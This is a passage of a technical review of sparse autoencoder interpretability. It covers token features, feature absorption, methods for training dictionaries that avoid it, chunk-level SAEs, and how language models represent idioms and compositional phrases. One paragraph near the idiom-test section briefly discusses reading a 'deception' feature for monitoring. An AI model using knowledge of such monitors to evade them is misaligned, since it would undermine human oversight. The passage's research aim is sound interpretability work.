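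The features that failed Wang and colleagues' test are not all surface features. Their judge, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted features into three groups: those where a concept explained at least six of the ten contexts, those where a surface rule alone explained at least eight, and those where no rule covered six. They report only the share in the concept group. Few of the others can be dead features, since less than 0.025% of the dictionary had been inactive for the previous ten million tokens. But Wang and colleagues told the judge to count named entities as surface rules and to ignore general similarity of topic, so a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge or for spaceflight could have failed.

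### What happens when a token feature is removed

Token features might be a by-product of SAE training that the language model doesn't use. To test this, Cho and colleagues removed the features one at a time, subtracting each feature's contribution from the activation wherever it was active and letting the model continue. They then measured how much the model's score, or logit, for the feature's token changed.

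For this experiment, Cho and colleagues instead selected features whose directions were close to the fixed vector the model starts with for one token. A feature qualified if its best match stood out from its second-best match more than for 99% of the features in that layer. This rule can select at most about 1% of each layer, so it can't measure how common token features are. It did correct a misleading result from the first method, which had found almost no token features in the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The second method found 2,872. They think the first method failed because converting these SAEs from one activation function to another had changed their activations.

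Removing a token feature lowered its token's score more than removing a random feature of similar strength in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for the number of tests. The layers came from seven combinations of a model and a set of SAEs. The results were weakest for one set of SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, with an effect in 9 of 26 layers. The effect remained in eight of nine checks against other features equally close to a token's vector. These checks tested whether the selection method had guaranteed the result, since removing a direction that resembles a token's vector could lower that token's score whatever the feature does.

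In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect exceeded 0.1 for 70% of the token features. Across all six models, it was that large for only 13% of features for content nouns, compared with 38% for function words and 58% for numbers. The score is for the token as the next word, and it is measured where the feature is active, usually just after the model has processed that same token. A drop in this score is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it doesn't show that the feature is necessary for processing the word's meaning.

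In Gemma 2 2B with Google's public SAEs, removing a token feature lowered its token's score by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. But removing early features disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as removing late ones. We would expect this if early token features supply information that later layers build on, while late ones act more directly on the output.

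Other features can sometimes make up for the missing one. Cho and colleagues read the token's rank directly from the altered layer. The rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 96–98% of token features in the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and a related DeepSeek model, but for only 62–71% in Google's SAEs for two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the difference to how the SAEs were trained, although the language models also differ.

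A comparison of two sets of SAEs on the same Gemma models matched 627 pairs of features for the same token. Removing a feature did more damage with BatchTopK SAEs than with Google's JumpReLU SAEs. But when the researchers changed only the activation function, removing JumpReLU features did more damage than removing TopK ones, so some other difference in training must also matter. The effect of removing a token's feature in one dictionary may not carry over to another dictionary for the same model.

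### A token in one kind of context

Many features are more selective than a string detector but still depend on a particular token. The best-known examples are the "the" features of Bricken and colleagues, each of which responds mainly to "the" in one kind of text. They don't correspond to word senses, because "the" means the same in a proof and in a recipe. They may still help predict the next word, which is more likely to be "theorem" in a proof and "oven" in a recipe.

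To identify such a feature, researchers need to change the token and the context separately:

| | The string "the" | Mathematical text | "The" in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" in a proof | Active | Active | Active |
| "the" in a recipe | Active | Silent | Silent |
| "a" in a proof | Silent | Active | Silent |

The feature's strongest examples would all come from the first row, where the three hypotheses make the same prediction. A test that changed only the context would cover the second row but not the third, so a researcher could mistake a feature that responds to "the" in mathematics for one that responds to mathematics in general.

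An SAE can also represent a token and its context with two features that are active together. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example with the text "Let u be f(8). Let w". The activation at the final "w" is 4 times a feature for the letter "w" plus 7 times a feature for a variable name after "Let". The second feature is also active for "x", "n" and "p", so the dictionary needs only one entry for that context.

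To cover 50 tokens in 20 kinds of text, an SAE needs 70 features if it represents tokens and contexts separately, and 1,000 if it has one for each combination. But a large enough dictionary can lower its sparsity penalty by using combinations, as it does when it splits general features into specific ones. A large number of "the" features is therefore weak evidence that the language model itself distinguishes that many kinds of "the".

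### Feature absorption

The same pressure can damage a general feature through feature absorption, in which the feature stops activating on some of its cases because a more specific feature has taken over its direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* by asking Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token.

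At layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". The model could still spell the word, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) correctly identified its first letter. A different feature, number 1085, was active on that token. It responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

The "short" feature also carried the spelling information. Its direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount in that direction. Removing it affected the model's choice of first letter far more than removing any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" part out of its direction, removing what remained had no significant effect.

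The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would learn this. Suppose that one direction stands for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, stands for the word "short". Both have length one, and the activation for "short" is their sum. The SAE could use both features, or it could give the "short" feature a direction halfway between the two:

| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Sum of activations |
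|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word, in either dictionary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Short", with separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Short", with absorption | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower penalty. Partial absorption helps too. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, analyse the case where the specific feature takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general direction. In this example, the sum for "short" is then

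$$(1-\alpha) + \sqrt{\alpha^2 + 1}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but full absorption still uses one of its k places instead of two, and leaves the other free to reduce the error elsewhere.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in an artificial dataset with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE absorbed the general direction into the specific feature. When the specific direction occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature was active at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

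This could affect tests of word senses. Suppose that a dictionary has a general feature for financial institutions and a specific one for the token "bank". If "bank" nearly always has its financial meaning in the training text, the token feature could absorb much of the general one. The general feature would then respond to "lender" and "credit union" but only weakly to "bank". A researcher who looked at the most active feature on "bank" would find the same token feature for both the financial and river meanings, and might wrongly conclude that the dictionary had no feature for the financial meaning.

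Absorption is harder to notice than ordinary splitting. In one case of splitting, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", which anyone who sees both can easily combine. With absorption, a "starts with S" feature can fail to activate on "short", and the examples that do activate it give no sign of this exception.

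To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a case as absorption only if removing one other feature, aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger effect on the model's answer than removing any other. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate is probably higher, because their method misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature is only weakened. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the spelling information to another token.

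### Training a dictionary to avoid absorption

Jin and colleagues argue that absorption happens because the usual penalty treats each token separately. Their method, C²R, looks at a whole batch of tokens. For each feature $i$, it finds the feature $j$ with the most similar direction and adds a penalty based on

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right)$$

Here, $Z_i$ is the list of feature $i$'s activations across the batch, and $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The term $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and C²R sets it to zero if it is negative.

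Suppose that a batch contains 100 words starting with S, of which 10 are "short". The numbers from the previous example then give:

| | Ordinary penalty | $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2$ | $\rho_{ij}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 100 + 10 = 110 | √100 + √10 ≈ 13.2 | 0 |
| Absorption | 90 + 10√2 ≈ 104.1 | √90 + √20 ≈ 14.0 | 0.5 |

Absorption lowers the ordinary penalty but raises both parts of the new one. This doesn't happen for every pair of features, but the mathematical condition that guarantees it held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs that Jin and colleagues checked.

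On Gemma 2 2B, C²R reduced absorption more than OrtSAE, an earlier method that discourages similar directions. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, but replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions changed its predictions more. C²R barely changed the scores for how accurately written descriptions predicted the features' activity. Reducing absorption therefore makes a feature's coverage more complete, but provides little evidence that more of the features track meanings.

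### Giving each token its own entry

Dooms and Wilhelm try to keep token information out of the features. They add a lookup table to the decoder with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec} + W_{lookup}(t)$$

The vector $W_{lookup}(t)$ depends only on the current token $t$. It starts as the activation the model computes for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The encoder works as before, but the features no longer have to reconstruct the part of the activation that can be predicted from the token alone.

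At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, adding a lookup table to the SAE gave equally accurate reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. Training also reached the ordinary SAE's accuracy 6 to 10 times faster. In every SAE with a lookup table, less than 5% of the features were active on any single token by itself, so the table removed most of the features it was designed to replace.

It is less clear what replaced them. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from, on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meanings. Adding a lookup table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for a ReLU SAE. But a public SAE without a lookup table scored 2.5, so scores differ between ordinary SAEs by about as much as the table raised them. Dooms and Wilhelm caution that the sample is too small for firm conclusions.

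Dooms and Wilhelm's list of examples suggests that many features moved only from single tokens to slightly longer strings. Among the first 25 features of the TopK SAE with a table, they describe only one, for film plots, as following the overall theme of a text. Most of the others responded to parts of words, pairs of tokens or other short patterns, such as a number before "feet" or "degrees". One was active only if the current token had already appeared in the prompt, so it tracked repetition rather than any particular string or meaning. They suggest extending the table to longer sequences, which would remove more of these patterns but need many more entries.

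### Encoding passages instead of tokens

Wang and colleagues change the SAE's input. They divide documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and average the activations $h_t$ in each chunk of length $L$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t$$

They train three kinds of SAE on these averages. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the language model processed separately. Joint-Chunk does both. Neighbouring passages often share a subject but not their exact wording, so recording particular words is less useful for Cross-Chunk's predictions.

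They compared these with two SAEs that work on individual tokens. One was a standard BatchTopK SAE, and the other, called Temporal, is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features. All five had 65,536 features and used the same billion tokens of text. In the census of concepts, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, against 17.2% for BatchTopK. Both figures depend on how one language model judged whether a surface rule was enough to explain a feature. The comparison is more reliable than either percentage because the same model judged both dictionaries, without labels showing which was which.

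The most direct test of whether the features depended on particular words used five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages. Wang and colleagues used 400 of them to choose one feature from each SAE, and set a threshold that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded. The language model then wrote two new versions of each of the 100 passages held back for the test. One kept the reasoning but removed the words that usually signal it, and the other kept the words but removed the reasoning.

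Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of passages that backtracked without the usual words, such as "wait". The features from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate the threshold allowed. The large difference in this invariance test would be hard to explain if Mean-Chunk's feature depended mainly on those words.

The results across all five kinds of reasoning are less impressive. Wang and colleagues average the share of wordless reasoning that a feature detects and the share of misleading passages that it rejects. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss all of the reasoning but reject every misleading passage. The token-level features scored below that, with BatchTopK at 46.6% and Temporal at 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored only moderately above 50%, between 59.2% and 64.0%.

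The test was also harder for the token-level SAEs in one respect, because the new versions removed or kept the words that had activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features. A chunk-level feature might depend on other words that the rewriting didn't target. On the original passages, only some of which contained the usual words, Temporal had the highest detection rate of the five SAEs.

Some of the difference may come from how the researchers scored the documents. A token-level feature counted as detecting the reasoning if it exceeded the threshold on any token, so it had hundreds of chances per document. When Wang and colleagues averaged the trained features' activations over 128-token chunks before applying the threshold, BatchTopK rejected 24 percentage points more of the misleading backtracking passages but detected 31 points fewer of the original ones.

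Chunk-level SAEs also did better on several practical tasks. Given one passage, Cross-Chunk's features ranked another passage from the same document in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for Temporal. The two passages shared few words, so matching vocabulary would not have been enough, but recognising the topic might have been, and Cross-Chunk's training had rewarded almost the same ability. Cross-Chunk was also the most accurate at sorting newer scientific papers into eight fields (82.9%), another task that mainly tests recognition of subject matter.

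Mean-Chunk was best at steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations and check whether the output moves towards the feature's description. A language model wrote those descriptions under instructions to find a pattern in the whole passage and not to look for a trigger word, which favoured chunk-level features. The researchers also tried several steering strengths for each feature and kept only the best result, so the scores show what a feature can achieve when its strength is tuned.

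These advantages come with a loss of detail. Mean-Chunk explains 93.8% of the variance in chunk averages, but an average doesn't show what each token contributed. If a passage uses "space" once for the region beyond the atmosphere and once for a gap, both uses go into the same vector, and the SAE can't assign a feature to either one. Predicting neighbouring passages loses further detail. As Wang and colleagues gave that task more weight in Joint-Chunk, the explained variance for the original chunk fell from 92.6% to 89.7%, and the features detected fewer of the original reasoning passages.

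Whether the loss matters depends on how long the behaviour lasts. Backtracking can extend over several sentences, and in the test passages it spans at least two 128-token chunks. A false sentence of 10 tokens makes up only about 2% of the average for a 512-token chunk, so a chunk-level feature could easily miss it.

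## Idioms and other fixed phrases

Some meanings belong to a short phrase rather than to one token or a whole passage. In "The old man kicked the bucket", no single word means dying, so features for "kick" and "bucket" would not show that the man died. A dictionary could have a feature for the phrase, but only if the language model combines the phrase's meaning into one activation. There is good evidence that models do something like this for names, long words and some idioms. There seems to be no published test of whether SAE features distinguish an idiom from the same words used literally.

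### Kinds of multiword expression

A multiword expression is a combination of words that is irregular in its form, its meaning or how often people use it. Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, concentrate on irregular meaning, where the parts do not directly predict the whole. The broader definition covers these kinds:

| Kind | Example | What is irregular |
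|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "by and large" (generally) | Ordinary grammar would not join these words, and none of them can change. |
| Decomposable idiom | "spill the beans" (reveal a secret) | The words have unusual meanings, but each matches part of the whole: "spill" is the revealing and "beans" are the secret. |
| Opaque idiom | "kick the bucket" (die) | No word matches any part of the meaning. |
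| Compound | "fairy tale", "birth rate" | This varies. "Birth rate" means roughly what its parts suggest, but a fairy tale need not have fairies in it. |
| Collocation | "strong coffee" | The meaning is regular, but speakers say "strong" and not "powerful". |

In 2002, Sag and colleagues considered handling idioms and other fixed phrases as important as telling word senses apart, according to *AStitchInLanguageModels* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith et al., 2021).

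SAE training favours common sequences, so many features respond to common pairs of tokens. A feature for a collocation such as "strong coffee" might exist only because the words often occur together, so it would not be evidence that the model stores a special meaning for the phrase.

### Irregular meaning and rigid form

An idiom can have an unpredictable meaning and still be flexible in form. *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis* (Mi, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction, drawing on a 1994 paper by the linguists Nunberg, Sag and Wasow. The ordinary meanings of "pop" and "question" are not enough to work out that "pop the question" means to propose marriage. But "The question was popped by him" still describes a proposal, whereas "The bucket was kicked by him" describes only a literal kick, not a death. The proposed explanation is that "pop" and "question"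 each carry part of their idiom's meaning, so they can change position in the sentence, while "bucket" carries no part of the meaning "die".

A phrase can also be fixed without having an irregular meaning. English speakers usually say "salt and pepper", although "pepper and salt" means the same thing.

Mi and colleagues tested whether decomposable idioms really are more flexible. For each idiom, they counted its uses in a large web corpus in the basic form and in four variants, such as the passive or a version with an added adjective. If $p_c$ is the share of uses with form $c$, the idiom's flexibility is

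$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

An idiom that is passive 10% of the time and otherwise in its basic form scores 0.47, and one spread evenly over all five forms scores 2.32. To measure decomposability, the study hid one word of the idiom at a time from BERT-family models and checked how much this changed the similarity between the sentence and a plain paraphrase.

The decomposability scores agreed only weakly with human ratings, and idioms with higher scores were slightly less flexible, although the explanation predicts that they should be more flexible. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because hiding a word can affect the score when the word merely identifies the idiom. Without "bucket", BERT may not process "kick the bucket" as an idiom, even though "bucket" contributes nothing to the meaning. A stronger reason to doubt the explanation is that people disagree about which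 idioms are decomposable. In a 1994 study that Mi and colleagues cite, people judged fewer than half of the idioms consistently.

Whatever its cause, the difference in flexibility is useful for testing features. The passive of "spill the beans" changes the word order but keeps the idiomatic meaning, so it can test whether a feature for the idiom is invariant to word order. The passive of "kick the bucket" keeps the main words but loses the idiomatic meaning, so it can test whether a feature discriminates between the idiom and a literal use of the same words.

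### Ratings and labelled examples

Researchers measure how compositional an expression is by asking people to rate it, for example from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (fully literal). Among the compounds Miletić and Schulte im Walde list, "birth rate" averages 4.7, "insurance policy" 4.4 and "fairy tale" 1.9. The ratings for "fairy tale" vary much more than those for "birth rate" (±1.3 against ±0.5).

A rating of this kind describes the expression in general, but testing features also requires its meaning in each sentence. *AStitchInLanguageModels* labels this meaning in 4,558 English examples of 223 compounds and 1,872 Portuguese examples of 113. "Gold mine" is idiomatic in an example that calls search data "a gold mine for marketing strategy", literal in one about an accident at a gold mine in Qixia, and a proper noun in a review of a restaurant called the Gold Mine. Another label, "meta usage",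 is for a phrase that is literal within a larger metaphor, such as the Word of God as "our life vest". Some compounds have several idiomatic meanings, such as "head hunter", which can mean a recruiter or a baseball pitcher who aims for the head.

Two judges labelled every example, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.887 in English and 0.807 in Portuguese (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Many of their disagreements were about proper nouns and meta usage, so the labels for ordinary cases look fairly reliable. A feature's mistakes on those cases would be harder to attribute to bad labels than its mistakes on fine word senses.

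*SemEval-2022 Task 2* (Tayyar Madabushi, Gow-Smith and colleagues, 2022) extended this dataset to 8,683 entries in English, Portuguese and Galician for a competition. One part of the competition was to tell literal uses of a phrase from idiomatic ones. In one pair of sentences, the first is about serving bourbon in an old hat, and the second is about a president for whom some of the trappings of power are not yet "old hat".

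The other part was closer to an invariance test. The organisers took a sentence $E$, such as one in which someone fears becoming a guinea pig, and made two new versions. In $E_c$ they replaced "guinea pig" with a correct paraphrase, "test subject", and in $E_i$ with an incorrect one, "pig". A model that represents the idiom correctly should give these similarities:

$$\text{sim}(E, E_c) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{sim}(E, E_i) = \text{sim}(E_c, E_i)$$

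A model could satisfy both equations by giving every pair of sentences a similarity of 1, so the organisers mixed in ordinary sentence pairs with known similarities. If researchers used the overlap between active SAE features as the similarity, they would need a similar precaution, because features that are active on nearly every sentence raise all the overlaps.

Topic is a problem in this kind of data too. The literal "gold mine" is in a report about mining and the idiomatic one is in an article about marketing, so a feature for either topic could separate them without representing the phrase. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) controls for topic better. For each of 107 idioms, a language model wrote literal and idiomatic examples in the same ten subject areas, such as sport, medicine and food. The dataset also includes versions that replace the idiom with an explanation,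 and separate texts that express the same idea. There are 10,700 texts in total. People checked every text for only 13 of the idioms, and for the rest they reviewed mainly those that an automatic check had flagged.

Golan Hashiloni and colleagues used these texts to test 24 embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for searching. Even the best models often failed to find texts that expressed an idiom's meaning in other words, and they relied heavily on shared words and topics. SAE features are different from these vectors, but they could rely on the same shortcuts.

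### Where the meaning of a phrase appears

An ordinary SAE takes in one token's activation at a time, so it can represent a phrase only if the language model has already combined the words. A model that reads from left to right can't do this until the phrase is recognisable. In "The old man kicked the bucket", the words after "kicked" could have been "the ball" or "the habit", so the meaning "died" normally becomes available at "bucket", or later if the deciding context comes afterwards. Someone who examined the features on "kicked" would probably find only features related to kicking, and might wrongly conclude that the dictionary had missed the idiom.

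The best evidence that models assemble larger units comes from names and words that span several tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single activation. On most tokens, the probes could recover some of this information well into the network. But their accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, even for the current token, when that token ended a name such as "Star Wars" or a word such as "northeastern", which Llama 2 splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

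Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole. That would explain the pattern, but the probe might also fail because the model still stores information about those tokens in a form that a probe trained on ordinary tokens can't detect.

Feucht and colleagues also used this loss of token information to search text for sequences that the model might treat as single vocabulary items. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3, it found about 900, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. Some of the others were plausible units, such as "gold medalists", but the method does not reliably list a model's phrases. "Break a leg" is one of the paper's opening examples, but they did not test idioms as a group.

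In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that the last token can represent a whole word. They took the activation at the end of a multi-token word in Llama 2 7B, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and prompted the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of words, it failed with activations from every layer.

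Their other results suggest how this happens. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attends more to the tokens before it than a single-token word does, and in later layers it attends less. For 85% of words, an MLP adds information about the whole word before the word can be read from the activation. But repeating a word requires only its identity, so the vector for "unhappiness" could support this test by recording the spelling without the meaning.

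### What happens with idioms

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, examined meaning more directly by comparing the last activation of "That was a piece of cake" with that of "That was easy" in Gemma 2 2B. By layer 4, their cosine similarity was about 0.6. It was below about 0.45 for near-copies such as "That was a slice of cake", which have almost the same literal meaning but lack the idiomatic one. The near-copies are a good control because many unrelated activations in a language model have fairly high similarities.

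The other seven idioms, including "kicked the bucket", showed a similar pattern. Attention moved information between the idiom's words mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the idiomatic meaning appeared in layers 3 to 5. Nearly all of this processing happened at the idiom's final token. This agrees with the results for names and long words, but eight very common idioms in one model are a small sample.

Gomes also looked for a general signal that a phrase is an idiom. One attention head helped to process most of the eight idioms, and it matched "bucket" with "kicked" with a score of 72. If the head used one signal for all idioms, it should also match "bucket" strongly with "missed", from "missed the boat", but that pair scored only 10. The head seems to have a separate pattern for each idiom. An SAE might therefore need a separate feature for each one, although these scores describe only how the head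 selects tokens, and the activation that an SAE receives contains other information too.

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether early processing affects what a model writes next. They used 245 idioms with plausible literal meanings, in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Here "sick" continues the idiomatic reading and "angry" continues the literal one. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities of 20 continuations for each reading.

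Replacing the output of attention in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B with its average value on the idiom's tokens lowered the idiomatic total by 0.30 and raised the literal total by 0.16. Copying the outputs of early MLPs and selected attention heads from the idiom into a literal paraphrase, "kick the container", raised the idiomatic total by 0.17, while copying the outputs of randomly selected components had almost no effect. The early layers therefore supply information that changes the model's predictions, in addition to making an idiom resemble its paraphrase.

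They found that the literal reading remains available after the model has computed the idiomatic one, which complicates any test of SAE features. At "because", the activation starts to favour the idiomatic reading after layer 4, but literal information also reaches the final prediction directly from the idiom's own tokens. A feature for kicking that is active on an idiomatic "kick the bucket" may therefore accurately reflect what the model is doing.

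The model also retrieves the idiomatic meaning even when the preceding sentence indicates the literal one. In literal contexts, disabling the MLP in layer 1 still lowered the idiomatic total by 0.33, and attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the model towards the literal reading. A feature for dying might therefore be briefly active in the early layers when the text describes a cow kicking a bucket of milk. Researchers would need to test several layers before deciding that the feature had failed.

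Earlier models were less consistent. Miletić and Schulte im Walde describe a study in which a model's vectors for idioms grouped by wording or grammar rather than by meaning. In another, translation models processed idioms partly as units, but switched to word-for-word translations when researchers removed information from their activations. Some idioms may therefore have no clear representation for an SAE to find.

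### Reading out a concept of several tokens

When a feature represents a whole phrase, common tools may show only part of the phrase. For example, the logit lens lists only single tokens, so a feature for "black hole" might appear as "black" and look like a feature for the colour.

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) present Concept Lens, a method for finding phrases that describe whole activations. It starts with single tokens such as "black" and has the language model complete them into candidate phrases. It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt, derives a vector for the phrase from the resulting activations, and ranks the phrases by how well their vectors match the activation being described.

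The researchers tested the method on 2,400 prompts that hint at a phrase without using it. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to infer that the object is a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". Averaged over five models, the method ranked the right phrase in its top ten 36.6% of the time with one technique for supplying the single tokens and 54.5% with the other. An older method that uses a fixed list of phrases did so 21.7% of the time. The main difficulty was proposing the right phrase as a candidate. When the researchers added it to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases for every model.

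When they also replaced one phrase's vector with another's inside the model, the answer for the new phrase entered the model's top ten predictions in 28–61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random vectors. This is good evidence that models have directions for concepts that take several tokens to write, and that these directions affect their answers. But most such concepts are not idioms, and the vectors come from prompts that name the phrase, not from an SAE. A dictionary might represent "black hole" with one feature or with several features for astronomy, gravity and darkness.

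In one example, Concept Lens ranked "humour or irony" 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same phrase was sincere. A discrimination test needs this kind of contrast, but a single selected example can't show how often the method works.

### A four-way test for "kick the bucket"

Gomes mentions that one could compare an idiom with its paraphrase through an SAE, but uses the model's full activations instead. A direct test of features could use four kinds of sentence. The table gives the predictions for five features that might all have strong examples containing "kicked the bucket":

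| Sentence | The string "kicked the bucket" | "Kicked" and "bucket" in any order | The idiom itself | The meaning "die" | A literal kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal: "The cow was restless and kicked the bucket." | Active | Active | Silent | Silent | Active |
| Idiomatic: "The farmer was ill for years and kicked the bucket." | Active | Active | Active | Active | Silent |
| Passive: "The bucket was kicked by the farmer." | Silent | Active | Silent | Silent | Active |
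| Paraphrase: "The farmer was ill for years and died." | Silent | Silent | Silent | Active | Silent |

Every column has a different pattern, so the four sentences together are enough to distinguish the five hypotheses. A test with only the first two sentences could not distinguish a feature for the idiom from one for dying, and a test with only the last two could not distinguish a feature for the two words from one for a literal kick.

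The activation should be measured at the end of the phrase or later. Taking the highest activation anywhere in the sentence would be misleading, because "ill for years" could activate a feature for death before the idiom begins. For the same reason, a feature for the topic of illness and death would have the same activation pattern as one for the meaning "die". A sentence such as "The farmer was ill for years and recovered" would help distinguish the two.

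English speakers don't read the passive "The bucket was kicked by the farmer" as an idiom, but a model might. If a feature for dying is active there, it may be because the model itself misinterprets the sentence. Researchers could check by adding "because he was so", as Oh and colleagues did, and seeing whether the model is more likely to continue with "sick" or "angry". If "sick" is more likely, the error is probably in the model's interpretation and not in the feature.

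Absorption could also produce a misleading result. If a feature for the idiom has absorbed the direction for dying, a general feature for dying could be active on "died" but inactive on the idiom. Researchers could detect this by removing the idiom's feature and checking whether the model's most likely continuation changes from "sick" to "angry".

The test would need several idioms, because a model may represent some far better than others. IdioLink already has literal, idiomatic and paraphrased texts on matched topics, but no systematic set of passives. Researchers could add these and include flexible idioms, which keep their idiomatic meaning in the passive, so the prediction is reversed. A feature for revealing secrets should stay active on "The beans were spilled by the minister", whereas a feature for the string "spilled the beans" should be inactive.

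The same design applies to a feature labelled "deception", because English has many idioms for deceiving people. The feature should be active on "The broker pulled the wool over her eyes" and "The broker misled her", but inactive on "She was cold in bed and pulled the wool over her eyes". A monitor would have to read the feature at "eyes" or later, because the earlier words don't show whether anyone is deceiving her.

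## Phrases whose meaning is built from their parts

A phrase is compositional if its meaning follows from its words and the way the language combines them. English speakers can understand "red triangle" without having met the phrase before, whereas they have to learn that "kick the bucket" means dying. An SAE might represent "red triangle" with separate features for "red" and "triangle" that it reuses in other phrases, or with one feature for the whole combination. The words alone don't determine a sentence's meaning, because "Dog bites man" and "Man bites dog" contain the same words but describe different events.

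### Three ways to encode a phrase

| Encoding | Features active on "red triangle" | Features for 100 colours and 100 shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | "red"; "triangle" | 200 |
| Combined | "red triangle" | 10,000 |
| Bound | "red" as the modifier; "triangle" as the main noun | 200 |

An additive encoding records which parts are present but not how they fit together. This isn't a problem for "red triangle", since there is only one sensible way to combine the two words. But "milk chocolate" is a kind of chocolate and "chocolate milk" is a kind of milk, and an additive encoding represents both the same way.

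A combined encoding has a separate feature for each phrase, so it can distinguish "chocolate milk" from "milk chocolate", but it has no feature for a phrase that never occurred in training. A bound encoding attaches each word to its role, so "milk" as a modifier activates a different feature from "milk" as the main noun. A word that can fill both roles needs two features, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of words, while the number of possible two-word phrases grows with the square of that number.

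### Why a large dictionary favours combinations

Suppose a language model represents "red triangle" by adding a direction for red to a direction for triangles, both of length one and at right angles. As in feature absorption, a single feature halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the activation perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty (√2 ≈ 1.41) than two separate features (1 + 1 = 2). The loss is therefore lower with the combined feature, even though the model built the phrase from two parts.

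The size of the dictionary limits how many combined features an SAE can learn. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes, which need six separate features or nine combined ones. With 100 of each, the 10,000 combinations would fill most of a dictionary with 16,384 entries. A combined feature also saves few activations overall if the combination is rare. We therefore expect an SAE to learn combined features mainly for common phrases, whether or not those phrases have any special meaning.

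*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on a very small network. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, like one of two colours and one of two shapes. When the two features varied in strength independently, the SAEs almost always learned the four combinations instead of the four original features.

This was an easy case for combinations, because two colours and two shapes give four individual features and only four combinations. In the comments on the post by Anders and colleagues, a reader objected that if the features always occur in pairs, the pairs may be the better description of the data. One of the authors agreed about the simplest version of the experiment, in which the paired features always had equal strength. The objection is weaker for another version, in which 75% of the inputs contained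 only one feature. The SAEs found the original features more often in that version, but still not reliably. Anders and colleagues expect the original features to return when each pair has many possible values, because any one combination is then rare, but they had not tested this.

### Evidence that features are composites

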